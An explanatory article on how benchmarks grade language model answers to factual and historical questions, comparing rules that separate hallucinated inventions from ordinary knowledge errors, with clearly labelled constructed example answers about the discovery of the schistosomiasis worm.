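# Distinguishing hallucination from knowledge error when grading language model answers to factual and historical questions

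## Two kinds of wrong answer and why graders separate them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use such models to answer factual questions, such as who signed a treaty, what a legal term meant in the eighteenth century, or when a town received its charter. Some of the answers are wrong, and the errors are of two kinds that look much alike. A knowledge error is a wrong statement about a real person, event, term, date or quantity, such as the wrong year for a real battle. A hallucination is a claim stated as fact that has no factual basis, such as a made-up quotation or a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Many researchers use "hallucination" for both kinds, so a published "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which errors the graders counted.

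### How graders put and mark a question

The simplest setting is the closed-book question, which the model must answer from memory, without documents or a search engine. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared the task to an exam for which a student has to memorise everything beforehand. They gave their models only the question, so any correct answer had to come from what the models had learned in training.

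Current tests usually add a short instruction. For *HalluScore*, a set of 827 Arabic questions, Alansari and Luqman (2026) told every model to answer realistically and briefly, without additional details. The prompt in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and adds that abstaining (declining to answer) is better than a wrong answer. The wording considerably affects how models answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) added an instruction that invited "I don't know", and the share of missed questions that they classed as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

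To mark a model's answer, a grader needs a verified answer to compare it with, called a reference answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, with the reference answer June 24, 1896. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the reference answer is 33.7738, and answers from 33.7586 to 33.8022 count as correct. Good questions of this type have a single correct answer that will not change next year. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses the same criteria.

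Comparing a model's answer with the reference answer is difficult. Roberts and colleagues first checked automatically for exact matches, then read 150 answers that this check had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Some of the others differed from the reference only in phrasing ("April 15th" for "April 15"), some were correct answers missing from the reference list, and some were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when they were asked.

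Partly for this reason, many graders now use a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes this as common practice for short factual answers. The judge prompt in *Cortex* (2026) contains the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and the judge must grade the answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* has a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. Alansari and Luqman used human annotators instead.

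Graders need to divide longer answers into claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false by themselves. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for his novels of alienation and surrealism. Of its two claims, the one about the prize is false, since Jon Fosse won it, but Murakami does write such novels.

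Graders may score an answer of several paragraphs with a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present 400 questions on the Chinese imperial examinations and 10,891 criteria that historians wrote by hand, about 27 per question. A separate list of penalties for all questions covers hallucinations and other errors that they consider intolerable.

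### One question and five answers

*HalluScore* includes the question "When was the schistosomiasis worm discovered?" Parasitic flatworms cause schistosomiasis, which is also called bilharzia after Theodor Bilharz, the German physician who found the worm in 1851. Adding the discoverer changes the question to "Who discovered the schistosomiasis worm, and when?" and the reference answer to "Theodor Bilharz, 1851".

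The five answers below are made up for illustration. No model produced them, and the pamphlet and the surgeon are inventions.

| | Constructed answer | Comparison with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Theodor Bilharz discovered it in 1861." | Right person, wrong year, no sign of doubt |
| B | "Theodor Bilharz discovered it in 1851, as he reports in his pamphlet *The Worm of the Nile Barges*." | Right person and year, but the pamphlet does not exist |
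| C | "I am not sure, perhaps 1861." | Wrong year, offered as a guess |
| D | "The naval surgeon Edwin Thackersley discovered it in 1848." | No such surgeon, and the year is wrong too |
| E | "I don't know." | No claim about the worm |

A judge following the *Cortex* prompt should mark A and D incorrect and E as not attempted. C is hard to grade because it both admits doubt and gives a wrong year. B should be marked incorrect, since the prompt gives that grade to any answer that "adds a false claim", but the judge would have to notice the false claim, and the reference answer doesn't mention pamphlets. *AA-Omniscience* counts an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer, as B does. The misdated discovery and the nonexistent surgeon therefore receive the same mark, and the nonexistent pamphlet may not lower the model's score.

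### How the word "hallucination" reached question answering

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry and psychology, where it means a perception without an external stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that researchers borrowed it because a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated text similarly reads as fluent and well grounded although the grounds are hard to find. According to Liu and colleagues, the term first referred in machine translation to translations unrelated to the original sentence.

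Research on summarisation made the definition stricter. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the input document, even if that part was true. For example, one system wrote of the "2016" London mayoral election when the article gave no year. The year was correct, but they still counted it as a hallucination, which they called "factual". By this rule, their annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles.

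The same paper distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document that reports an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a summary that adds a flood contains an extrinsic one.

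A closed-book question comes with no document for the answer to be faithful to, but researchers applied the word "hallucination" to closed-book answers anyway. As early as 2020, Roberts and colleagues wrote that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". The standard definition in the 2022 survey was still content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which left it unclear what the source was for a closed-book question. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe in *HalluLens* how some later surveys resolved this by treating real-world facts as the source.

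*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a second pair of terms. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic. The two standards can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks for his address, the model replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not.

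Neither pair does much to separate the answers in the table, because A, B and D all fall on the factuality side. The 2023 survey comes closer by dividing that side into contradiction and fabrication. A contradicts the record, while B and D contain fabrications. Bang and colleagues prefer not to call factual errors hallucinations, and instead compare answers with the model's training data.

Usage has not settled since. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they questioned, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

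### Why graders want two labels

One argument for separating the two kinds of error is that they take different amounts of time to check. Anyone who doubts answer A can look up Bilharz and find 1851 within a minute. Checking answer B means searching a library catalogue for the pamphlet. It is not there, but many nineteenth-century pamphlets are missing from catalogues, so the reader tries another catalogue, suspects a misspelt title and perhaps writes to an archive. This can take hours, and an empty search never quite proves that the pamphlet does not exist. D probably falls somewhere between the two, because a search for the discovery itself soon leads to Bilharz.

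This argument is based on how research works rather than on measured effects, and it has exceptions. For example, a wrong dose for a real drug is a knowledge error, but it can do far more harm than an invented pamphlet.

The second argument is that the two failures may need different remedies. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining when uncertain reduces a model's invented content without adding knowledge, whereas supplying documents can add the missing facts. A model that declined to answer instead of naming Thackersley would avoid inventing a name but still lack the information about Bilharz. The remedies do overlap, since either giving the model an encyclopedia article or having it abstain could prevent both A and D.

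The general idea has some experimental support. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models. They divided the confident errors by whether the model ever gave the right answer when the question was reworded, or when the instruction or sampling settings were changed. For the seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty, about 30% of the flagged errors were corrected when the right answer could be recovered in this way, compared with about 4% when it could not. A single error rate would have hidden that difference. But this division does not match the one between a wrong date and an invented source, since either could fall into either group. The evidence that these two respond to different treatment is therefore indirect.

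Answer B shows a more practical reason for the distinction. Its main answer is right, but a grader who can only mark it "correct" or "incorrect" must either ignore the pamphlet or give no credit for the correct date. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Hallucination to Truth* that binary scoring tends to overlook finer inaccuracies. Alansari and Luqman addressed this problem by labeling a response a "partial hallucination" when its main answer was correct but came with false or unsupported details.

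### The case for a single error count

Not everyone accepts that the distinction is worth making. A student who copies either "1861" or "Edwin Thackersley" into an essay has written something false and had no warning. Kim and colleagues stress that a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it, which is true of both A and D. They therefore separate confident answers from hedged ones, and a wrong date and an invented person can both be classed as confident.

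Several definitions are similarly broad. Liu and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by the graders' chosen standard of truth, so the wrong year in A is enough. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) reports the broadest definition, a formal one from earlier theoretical work. Let *f*(*s*) be the one correct output for a question *s*, and *h*(*s*) the model's output. The model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, *h*(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*) for some *s*. Applied to single answers, this definition would count even E as a hallucination, because "I don't know" is not "Theodor Bilharz, 1851".

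A single count also takes less work, and it avoids a difficulty. The "1861" in answer A may be a slip for a date the model had stored, or a number based on no stored date, and the text is the same either way. If the two labels described what went on inside the model, a grader reading the answer could not assign them. Graders can use the labels only to describe what the claim is about, because an outsider can check that Bilharz and his discovery are real and that Thackersley is not.

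However, the single count can also miss invented sources, the errors that can waste the most of a reader's time. Liu and colleagues allow a claim to be true, false or unknown, and do not treat unknown claims as hallucinations. The year in A is plainly false. For the pamphlet in B, a grader may find only that no catalogue lists it. Unless the rules treat the catalogues as complete, the claim stays unknown and is not counted. Graders who keep two labels have to run that extra search for every source a model names. They can still add the two figures later, whereas a grader who recorded only a total would have to recheck the answers to separate them.

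## Choosing the rule that separates hallucination from knowledge error

Graders who keep both labels need a written rule for choosing between them. Three benchmarks that include history questions, all published between April and August 2026, use conflicting rules. *ProHist-Bench* (Gao and colleagues), a set of 400 questions on the Chinese imperial examinations, separates errors by content, so an invented source and a wrongly converted date fall into different groups. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman) goes by whether the model expressed doubt. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers, counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any false or unsupported claim.

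### Dividing errors by content

Gao and colleagues wrote six penalties that apply to every question in ProHist-Bench. One is for colloquial language. The other five concern facts, with three classed under hallucination and two under knowledge accuracy.

| Penalty | What triggers it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate academic formulation | Applying a social science theory mechanically, or drawing an unsuitable analogy | Hallucination |
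| Fabrication of references or materials | Inventing a cited work or a historical source | Hallucination |
| Missing citations | Quoting a Classical Chinese text without a standard citation | Hallucination |
| Chronological conversion errors | Converting a Chinese era name to the wrong year of the Common Era | Knowledge accuracy |
| Core concept errors | Failing to understand a historical term, or completely misinterpreting it | Knowledge accuracy |

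Chinese sources date events by the year of an emperor's reign, and it is easy to make mistakes when converting these dates for modern readers. A sample question in the paper gives the 46th year of the Qianlong era as 1749, but the era began in 1736, so its 46th year was 1781. A model that made the same mistake would incur a penalty for knowledge accuracy, because the emperor and the era are real and a reader with a conversion table can correct the year.

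The paper defines hallucination as content that seems plausible and self-consistent "but lacks a factual basis". An invented reference fits this definition. An accurate quotation from Mencius that doesn't name the passage does not, because it has a factual basis and only the citation is missing. Readers can't easily tell whether an uncited quotation is genuine, but a grader can look for the passage. If it exists, the fault is an omission, and if it doesn't, the penalty for fabrication already applies.

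The penalty for unsuitable theories and analogies also fits awkwardly under hallucination, since the theory and the events may both be real. It can overlap with the penalty for core concept errors as well. In their case studies, Gao and colleagues describe models that had to explain *huishi*, the metropolitan examination. The term became standard under the Ming and Qing dynasties, but some models loosely equated it with *shengshi*, an examination of the earlier Tang and Song dynasties. A grader could count this as a hallucination, because the analogy is unsuitable, or as a knowledge error, because the model misunderstood the term. The list of penalties has no rule for choosing between them.

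The knowledge penalties are also narrow. If a model gives the wrong year for the founding of an academy without converting it from an era name, neither penalty applies. The answer may miss a point that the right year would have earned, but the judge has no penalty for recording the mistake as a knowledge error. Counting only the penalties would therefore undercount knowledge errors.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also divides false claims by content, with a test that works for any subject. A claim that established knowledge can directly refute is a "fact contradiction", and one that nobody can verify is a "fact fabrication". It calls both hallucinations, but the division is close to the one between a knowledge error and an invention.

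Contradictions and fabrications each have two subtypes. A contradiction is either a recall error, meaning a single wrong fact, or an inference error, such as confusing two periods or reversing a cause and its effect. A fabrication either introduces an entity that does not exist or attaches an invented claim or quotation to a real one. In an example from the paper, a model is asked for three pre-trained models for processing language and lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF is a real method for weighting the words in a document, but it isn't a pre-trained model, so this is a recall error. If the model had made up a name, the error would have been a fabricated entity.

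This test easily separates answer A from answer B in the earlier table of constructed answers, because any reference work refutes the year 1861 but none directly refutes the pamphlet. Answer D is harder to classify. Its surgeon, Edwin Thackersley, is a fabricated entity, but the claim that he discovered the worm contradicts the established record, which credits Theodor Bilharz, so the test classes it as a contradiction. A grader can avoid this problem by labelling the surgeon's existence and the discovery as separate claims, but the published definitions don't require that.

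Xu and colleagues mostly avoided such decisions by creating errors on purpose. They had GPT-4o insert an error of a chosen type into a correct text, so they knew the intended label beforehand. When annotators checked 1,240 of these samples for the test set, only about 66% matched the type's definition and met the other criteria. The annotators edited many of the rest to fit. Errors that models make by accident are probably no easier to classify.

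### Dividing errors by expressed doubt

Alansari and Luqman class a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but only as an error if the model expresses uncertainty, hesitation or a lack of knowledge.

| What the annotator finds | Label |
|---|---|
| The answer contradicts verified sources | Factual hallucination |
| The answer misinterprets the question | Faithfulness hallucination |
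| The question is ambiguous, unknown or unanswerable, and the answer is a fabricated fact | Factual hallucination |
| The answer contains wording such as "many people believe" | Factual hallucination |
| The answer is "I don't know" or "this question cannot be answered" | No hallucination |
| The answer is cautious | No hallucination |
| The answer is not fluent but contains the correct answer | No hallucination |
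| The answer is not a hallucination overall but includes some inaccurate information | No hallucination, and the annotator copies out the inaccurate words |

These rules work well for questions with a false premise, which penalties like those of ProHist-Bench don't cover. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif et al., 2026), a report on a competition to build hallucination detectors, gives an example from the dataset. The question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, but he graduated from the University of Damascus, in 1945. The model Allam answered "In the year 1945", and the annotators labelled this a hallucination. The year is right for his real graduation, and the model invented no person or source, but the answer would lead readers to believe that Qabbani studied in Cairo.

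The general definition is less clear than the rules. Alansari and Luqman define a hallucination as "the generation of an unsupported real-world fact" and an error as any other incorrect output. Taken literally, this would make the pamphlet in answer B a hallucination, since nothing supports it, and the year in answer A an error, since the evidence contradicts it. But under the first annotation rule, the year is a hallucination, because the rule covers everything that contradicts verified sources. The definition and the rule are compatible only if "unsupported" includes "contradicted". In that case, the definition no longer separates different kinds of false claim, and only expressed doubt distinguishes an error from a hallucination.

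The definition also has a smaller flaw. If an error is "any other" incorrect output, then no hallucination is an error, but according to the paper's next sentence, all hallucinations are errors. Counting hallucinations as errors is easier to work with because readers can then treat them as a share of all wrong answers.

Two of the rules about wording are hard to reconcile. One question in the dataset is whether cracking one's fingers causes disease. The answer "Many people believe it causes arthritis" counts as a hallucination, although it is probably true as a statement about people's beliefs. "It may possibly cause arthritis" suggests the same false conclusion but doesn't count as a hallucination, because it is worded cautiously. The rule about popular belief presumably exists because *HalluScore* contains many questions on myths and misconceptions, and a model could otherwise repeat a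 myth without endorsing it. A grader who applies the rules to history would need an exception to this one, since "many contemporaries believed that the king had been poisoned" can be a good historical statement.

A more serious problem is that the results don't show knowledge errors as a separate category. The annotators recorded a 1 for a hallucinated answer and a 0 for any other, so a correct answer, a wrong guess and "I don't know" all receive a 0. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by putting "perhaps" in front of every answer, without getting any more questions right. Instructions can have a similar effect, as Kim and colleagues found when they invited models to say "I don't know". The *HalluScore* prompt pushes the rate up, because it asks for brief answers, which leave little room to express doubt. Reports that use this rule should give the prompt and the share of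 correct answers alongside the hallucination rate.

The last rule in the table covers answers like B, which have a correct main answer and a false addition. These were rare, making up between 0 and about 4% of each model's answers. The paper describes its figures for the 17 models, 0.00 to 0.04, as percentages, but they must be proportions, because a single answer out of 827 is already 0.12%. The instruction to be brief probably kept the number down. On questions that call for a paragraph with references, a rule that excuses false additions would excuse far more.

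### Counting every false claim

Bekhouche and colleagues label an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that is incorrect, fabricated, unsupported, misleading or inconsistent with the context. Annotators had to read the whole answer. An answer that is correct on the main point is still labeled hallucinated if the model adds a wrong date, quotation, number or source.

One of their examples is a question about which surah, or chapter, of the Qur'an has two places where the reader prostrates. The right answer is Surat al-Hajj, at verses 18 and 77. The model named the right surah but gave the verses as 18 and 29, and the annotators labelled the answer hallucinated. They marked the exact characters at fault, which were only the number 29, and wrote an explanation with the correction.

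Differences of wording or calendar don't matter under this rule. A date in the Islamic Hijri calendar counts as correct if it refers to the same event as the Gregorian date in the reference answer. If a model converts a Hijri date wrongly, its answer contains an incorrect claim and therefore counts as hallucinated. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, treat a wrongly converted Chinese date as a matter of knowledge accuracy. Two historians could therefore classify the same conversion error differently.

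Bekhouche and colleagues sort the marked passages by type of error, although their label for the whole answer does not distinguish between types. Across Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, 58.9% of the passages are factual contradictions, meaning wrong values such as an incorrect date, person or place, and 11.1% are fabrications. Most of the rest are "context inconsistencies", which include unsupported claims and real statements attributed to the wrong source.

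The model gave hallucinated answers to 35.3% of the history questions, but 79.8% of the faulty passages in history were contradictions. These are wrong statements of the kind that ProHist-Bench puts, or would put if its list were longer, under knowledge accuracy, so someone who takes "hallucination" to mean invention would badly misread the 35.3% figure. The share of contradictions can't be converted into an exact rate of invention per answer, because an answer may contain several faulty passages. Other researchers may also have to sort the passages again, because the paper's list of fields in the released files includes each passage's position and explanation but not its type.

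Some of the types overlap. An "entity error" is an incorrect person in place of the right one, and a "fabricated entity" is someone whom no source attests, so Thackersley is both. A "fabricated source" is one that does not exist "or is not verified", so the type covers both an invented pamphlet and a real one that the annotators couldn't find. This doesn't change the label on the whole answer, since unsupported claims count anyway. Counting unsupported claims matters for history, where true details often survive in a single archive or an obscure local study, because a model that reports such a detail correctly can receive the same label as one that made it up.

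The rule is also sensitive to answer length. Among answers of at most five words, 20.2% were hallucinated, compared with 59.3% of those with 16 to 30 words. The share was slightly lower for longer answers, at 51.3% for 31 to 60 words and 56.1% for more than 60, so length isn't the only cause. Questions that need longer answers may also be harder. Still, each extra claim is another chance to fail, so a model that explains its answers will tend to look worse than one that gives only a name.

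In the competition report, Alansari and colleagues restate the rule so that an answer is free of hallucination when all factual claims "relevant to the question" are correct and adequately supported. The original rule, from Bekhouche and colleagues, doesn't limit the check to relevant claims. If a model gives the right date for a battle and adds a false remark about the general's childhood, the answer fails under the original rule but might pass under the restated one.

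### Using the training data as the standard

All of these rules compare an answer with the world. Bang and colleagues argue in *HalluLens* that this comparison measures factuality, which is separate from hallucination. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the prompt neither supports nor refutes. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the prompt. Usually, only the extrinsic kind matters for a closed-book question.

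The paper's main example is a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 replies that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. After the Paris games of 2024 this is false, but it agrees with what the model learned, so it is a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document in the prompt states that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the reply "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination. The paper also gives the example of Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. If a model describes the shop's collection of novels, the description is an extrinsic hallucination because it has no basis in the training data.

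The definition is appealing because it distinguishes a model that repeats a bad source from one that makes something up. Historians make a similar distinction between a student who copied a misprint and one who invented a date. The definition would also settle some disputes over contested history, since Bang and colleagues don't count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contains evidence for it.

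Graders usually can't inspect the training data. To classify answer A, they would need to know whether any book or web page in that data dated Bilharz's discovery to 1861. According to the paper, an answer is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if other parts contradict it. A single misprinted web page could therefore make A a factual error instead of a hallucination, and a grader who has only the answer can't tell whether the training data included such a page.

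Bang and colleagues work around this with two substitute tests. They write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models, and treat wrong answers as inconsistent with that data. They also ask about entities that don't exist, assuming that the training data can't support any claim about them. The second test is convincing for invented names, but the first is weaker because Wikipedia is only part of the training data. If a different page in that data contains the wrong date, an answer that repeats it is consistent with the data but fails the test. Graders who use the Wikipedia questions are still comparing short answers with a reference text, although they have good reason to think that the model was trained on it.

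### The five answers under three rules

The table below applies the rules of the three benchmarks from 2026 to the constructed answers about the schistosomiasis worm. The correct answer is Theodor Bilharz, 1851. ProHist-Bench covers only the imperial examinations, so its column applies its penalties outside the subject they were written for.

| Answer | ProHist-Bench, Gao and colleagues | *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman | *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche and colleagues |
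|---|---|---|---|
| A: Bilharz, 1861, stated flatly | Nearest to a knowledge error, but no penalty covers a plain wrong date | Factual hallucination | Hallucinated, with "1861" marked |
| B: Bilharz, 1851, with an invented pamphlet | Hallucination, as a fabricated reference | No hallucination, with the false words copied out | Hallucinated, with the pamphlet marked |
| C: "I am not sure, perhaps 1861" | As for A, since no penalty mentions doubt | No hallucination, only an error | No rule for doubt, but probably hallucinated because the year is wrong |
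| D: Edwin Thackersley, 1848 | Fits the definition of hallucination, but the penalty for fabrication covers only sources and materials | Factual hallucination | Hallucinated, with the name and the year marked |
| E: "I don't know" | No penalty | No hallucination | No explicit rule, but probably not hallucinated |

E is the only answer that no rule labels a hallucination. If the likely readings are right, the *HalluScore* rules classify A and D as hallucinations, while the ProHist-Bench penalties classify B and D as hallucinations. Both would give a hallucination rate of two in five, even though they agree only on D, so a reader who saw only the rates might wrongly conclude that the benchmarks agree. The *HalluTruthQA-4K* rule gives a rate of four in five for the same set.

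Gaps in the rules affect the results as much as the stated differences do. The ProHist-Bench penalty for fabrication mentions references, sources and materials but not people. A judge who reads it strictly would apply no penalty for Thackersley, while one who reads it loosely would count him under "materials". Inventing a person is one of the clearest cases of hallucination, so anyone who adapts the list should add people and events.

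Two of the three sets of rules don't cover answers that express doubt. Bekhouche and colleagues define a hallucinated answer as one that contains an incorrect claim, but "perhaps 1861" could be read as claiming either that the discovery took place in 1861 or only that it might have. Their annotators may well have seen such answers, but the guidelines don't record how they handled them.

E is easier to classify, though it still takes some interpretation. "I don't know" makes no factual claim that could be wrong. *HalluTruthQA-4K* has a type for responses that fail to provide a usable factual answer, which could describe E, but the subtypes are irrelevant and unintelligible responses, and E is neither.

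### Why rates under different rules don't compare

Combining datasets labeled under different rules can give a detector inconsistent labels. In the competition described in *Halluscoring 2026*, detectors read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer is hallucinated. To get more data, Alansari and colleagues trained and developed detectors on a mixture of *HalluScore* and *HalluTruthQA-4K*. An answer with the right date and an invented source is labeled "no hallucination" in one dataset and "hallucination" in the other, and the detector cannot tell from the answer which rule applies.

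Detector scores fell sharply in the final test on new questions, which used only *HalluScore* answers. The organisers measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a hallucinated answer a higher score than a non-hallucinated one. Random guessing would score 50 and a perfect detector 100. The winning team's detector scored 94.13 on the mixed development data and 77.17 on the test.

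Alansari and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions, which probably explain most of it. Conflicting labels may have contributed, but answers like B can't have added much to the drop, because they made up at most about 3% of the *HalluScore* data for the five models whose answers the organisers used. Wrong answers that express doubt may also have caused conflicting labels, but the papers don't report how many there were. The mixture would be riskier for long answers, in which false additions are more common.

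A published hallucination rate should be reported with the rule used to grade the answers, but the rule alone doesn't make two rates comparable. Both datasets include answers from Fanar-1-9B, an Arabic language model. Under the stricter *HalluTruthQA-4K* rule, 35.3% of its answers to history questions were hallucinated, compared with 84.17% under the more lenient *HalluScore* rule. The main reason is likely to be the choice of questions. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman kept questions that had misled several models, then wrote 500 more that targeted the same weaknesses. They also count any question as historical if it requires knowledge from before 1999.

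### What speaks for each rule

Dividing errors by content suits history teaching, editing and any other work in which people correct the answers afterwards, because they need to replace a wrong year but remove an invented source and whatever the model based on it. Of the rules described here, the ProHist-Bench penalties come closest to what a historian would object to in an essay, but they need some changes before anyone uses them elsewhere. Simple errors in dates and names should count as knowledge errors, invented people and events as fabrications, and missing citations as a separate category. The test in *HAD* is a better starting point for general subjects, because the grader checks whether the record refutes a claim and doesn't depend on a list made for one field.

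The *HalluScore* rule is useful for measuring whether a model misleads people who can't check its answers, since a guess labeled as a guess at least warns them. But the rule rewards caution whether or not the model knows anything. It also doesn't penalize invented details in answers that are otherwise right, so it is a poor choice for testing how well a model cites sources.

The *HalluTruthQA-4K* rule has the strongest case if the purpose is to decide which answers can be published unchanged, because an encyclopedia editor wants to reject answer B as well as answer A. The annotator also doesn't have to choose between two kinds of error before labeling an answer, which removes one source of disagreement. However, the resulting rate mostly reflects wrong facts, at least in history and science, so it should not be used as evidence of how often a model invents things.

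The definition in *HalluLens* is most useful to developers, who can search their own training data to find out whether a wrong date came from a bad source or had no source at all. If it came from a bad source, better data might help. Outside graders can use the questions about nonexistent entities, but they can't apply the definition directly to most historical errors.

A grader who is unsure of the purpose of the grading, or expects it to serve several, can record two things about every false claim. The first is whether the evidence contradicts the claim, a search finds nothing either way, or the claim names something that does not exist. The second is whether the model expressed doubt. If the grader also notes whether the main answer was correct, they can calculate a rate under any of the three rules from 2026, apart from special cases such as missing citations and false premises. This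 takes more work than assigning a single label, but it records Bilharz's misdated discovery and his nonexistent pamphlet as different kinds of error, even if a later reader uses different names for them.

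## Preparing the questions and reference answers

The kinds of errors graders find depend heavily on the questions they ask, even when they apply the same rule to the same model. Questions about obscure dates produce mostly knowledge errors, because a wrong answer is usually a wrong year for a real event, while questions about people who never lived produce mostly fabrications. A mistake in a reference answer can also lead graders to mark a correct answer wrong.

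### Which questions bring out which failure

The nonexistent animal example below comes from *HalluLens*, and the others come from *HalluScore*. Neither benchmark sorts wrong answers this way, so the last column is a judgement about what graders are likely to find.

| Type of question | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | What was a pearl diver's mid-season payment called? | Knowledge error, such as the name of a different payment, or an invented term |
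| False premise | When did Saudi Arabia gain independence from colonial rule? | A real date attached to an event that never happened |
| Nonexistent entity | What can you tell me about the animal *Penapis lusitanica*? | Fabrication |
| Quotation | Who said that he loved those who pointed out his faults? | Knowledge error, naming a real person who did not say it |
| Misconception | What colour are white blood cells? | Knowledge error that many people share |

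Asking about rare facts is the simplest way to find knowledge errors. Alansari and Luqman found that models struggled with old Gulf terms for fishing and pearl diving, which recent texts seldom use. Bang and colleagues controlled rarity more systematically in questions they wrote from Wikipedia. They ranked pages by how easily other pages lead to them through links, divided the ranking into ten groups and drew 500 pages from each. This lets a grader measure how errors change with rarity. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave more wrong answers on rare topics. Llama 3.1 405B's error rate on the questions it answered stayed fairly level, but it gave fewer correct answers on the harder questions.

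Answers to questions with a false premise are harder to grade. Suppose a question asks when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule. Ibn Saud proclaimed the kingdom in 1932, and no colonial power has ruled it. A model that answers "1932" gives a real date but accepts the false premise, so the reference answer should explain what is wrong with the question. It also has to account for Ottoman rule over parts of the present country, including the Hejaz, which lasted until the First World War. An answer that mentions the end of that rule would not be plainly wrong.

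Answers to questions with impossible premises are easier to grade. One question in *HalluScore* is whether fasting on the 10th of Muharram is valid if the day coincides with Eid. The two can never coincide in the Islamic calendar, but Alansari and Luqman report that some models discussed whether fasting was allowed without first pointing this out.

Questions about quotations need careful wording because the evidence for who said them is often only tradition. For the saying about faults, the reference answer is Omar bin Al-Khattab, the second caliph, but the accompanying explanation states only that the quote is "historically attributed" to him. A safer question would ask who is traditionally credited with the saying. Naming a different caliph would then be a knowledge error, while adding a nonexistent book would be a fabrication.

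Questions about common misconceptions are less useful for measuring how often a model invents facts. Bang and colleagues argue that errors on TruthfulQA, a widely used English set of 817 questions, often come from human falsehoods in the training data. For example, a model that repeats a popular myth about a king is wrong, but it didn't make up the myth.

The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when the fact stays the same. Alansari and Luqman asked models whether cracking one's fingers causes disease, and separately whether it could lead to arthritis. Some models correctly answered no to the first question but suggested a link when asked the second. Asking each question in two or three ways would show whether an error comes from the model's knowledge or from the phrasing.

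The format also limits which errors are possible. A model that picks from a list can choose the wrong date, but it can't invent a source. Bekhouche and colleagues give each question in *HalluTruthQA-4K* one correct answer and five wrong ones, so a random guess is right one time in six. They label hallucinations only in the free-form answers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of historical ability and found that models did much worse on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. They also did worse on global history than on Western history, and on new questions than on ones they had probably seen in training. Since the tests differ in several ways, the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to format.

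### Questions about things that do not exist

The most direct way to test for fabrication is to ask about something that does not exist. Any specific description of it is then invented, so the grader only needs to be sure that the thing is not real. Bang and colleagues prepared two sets of such questions.

For the first set, the researchers swapped words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They checked the new names against a database of more than 145,000 taxonomic records or a list of 250,000 medicines, and produced 2,000 names for each of the four groups. For the second set, two language models made up names for businesses, events and products, and a third combined them. The researchers checked the resulting 1,950 names with a web search.

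They then measured the false acceptance rate, the share of answers that treat the nonexistent thing as real. Among 13 models from 2024, the average rate across the two sets ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.4% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the mixed names but only 18.7% of the names in the second set. All 13 models did worse on the mixed names, perhaps because an unfamiliar Latin name looks like the name of one of the many real species that few texts mention. The models are too old for these rates to show how current ones would do, but anyone can repeat the test with new names.

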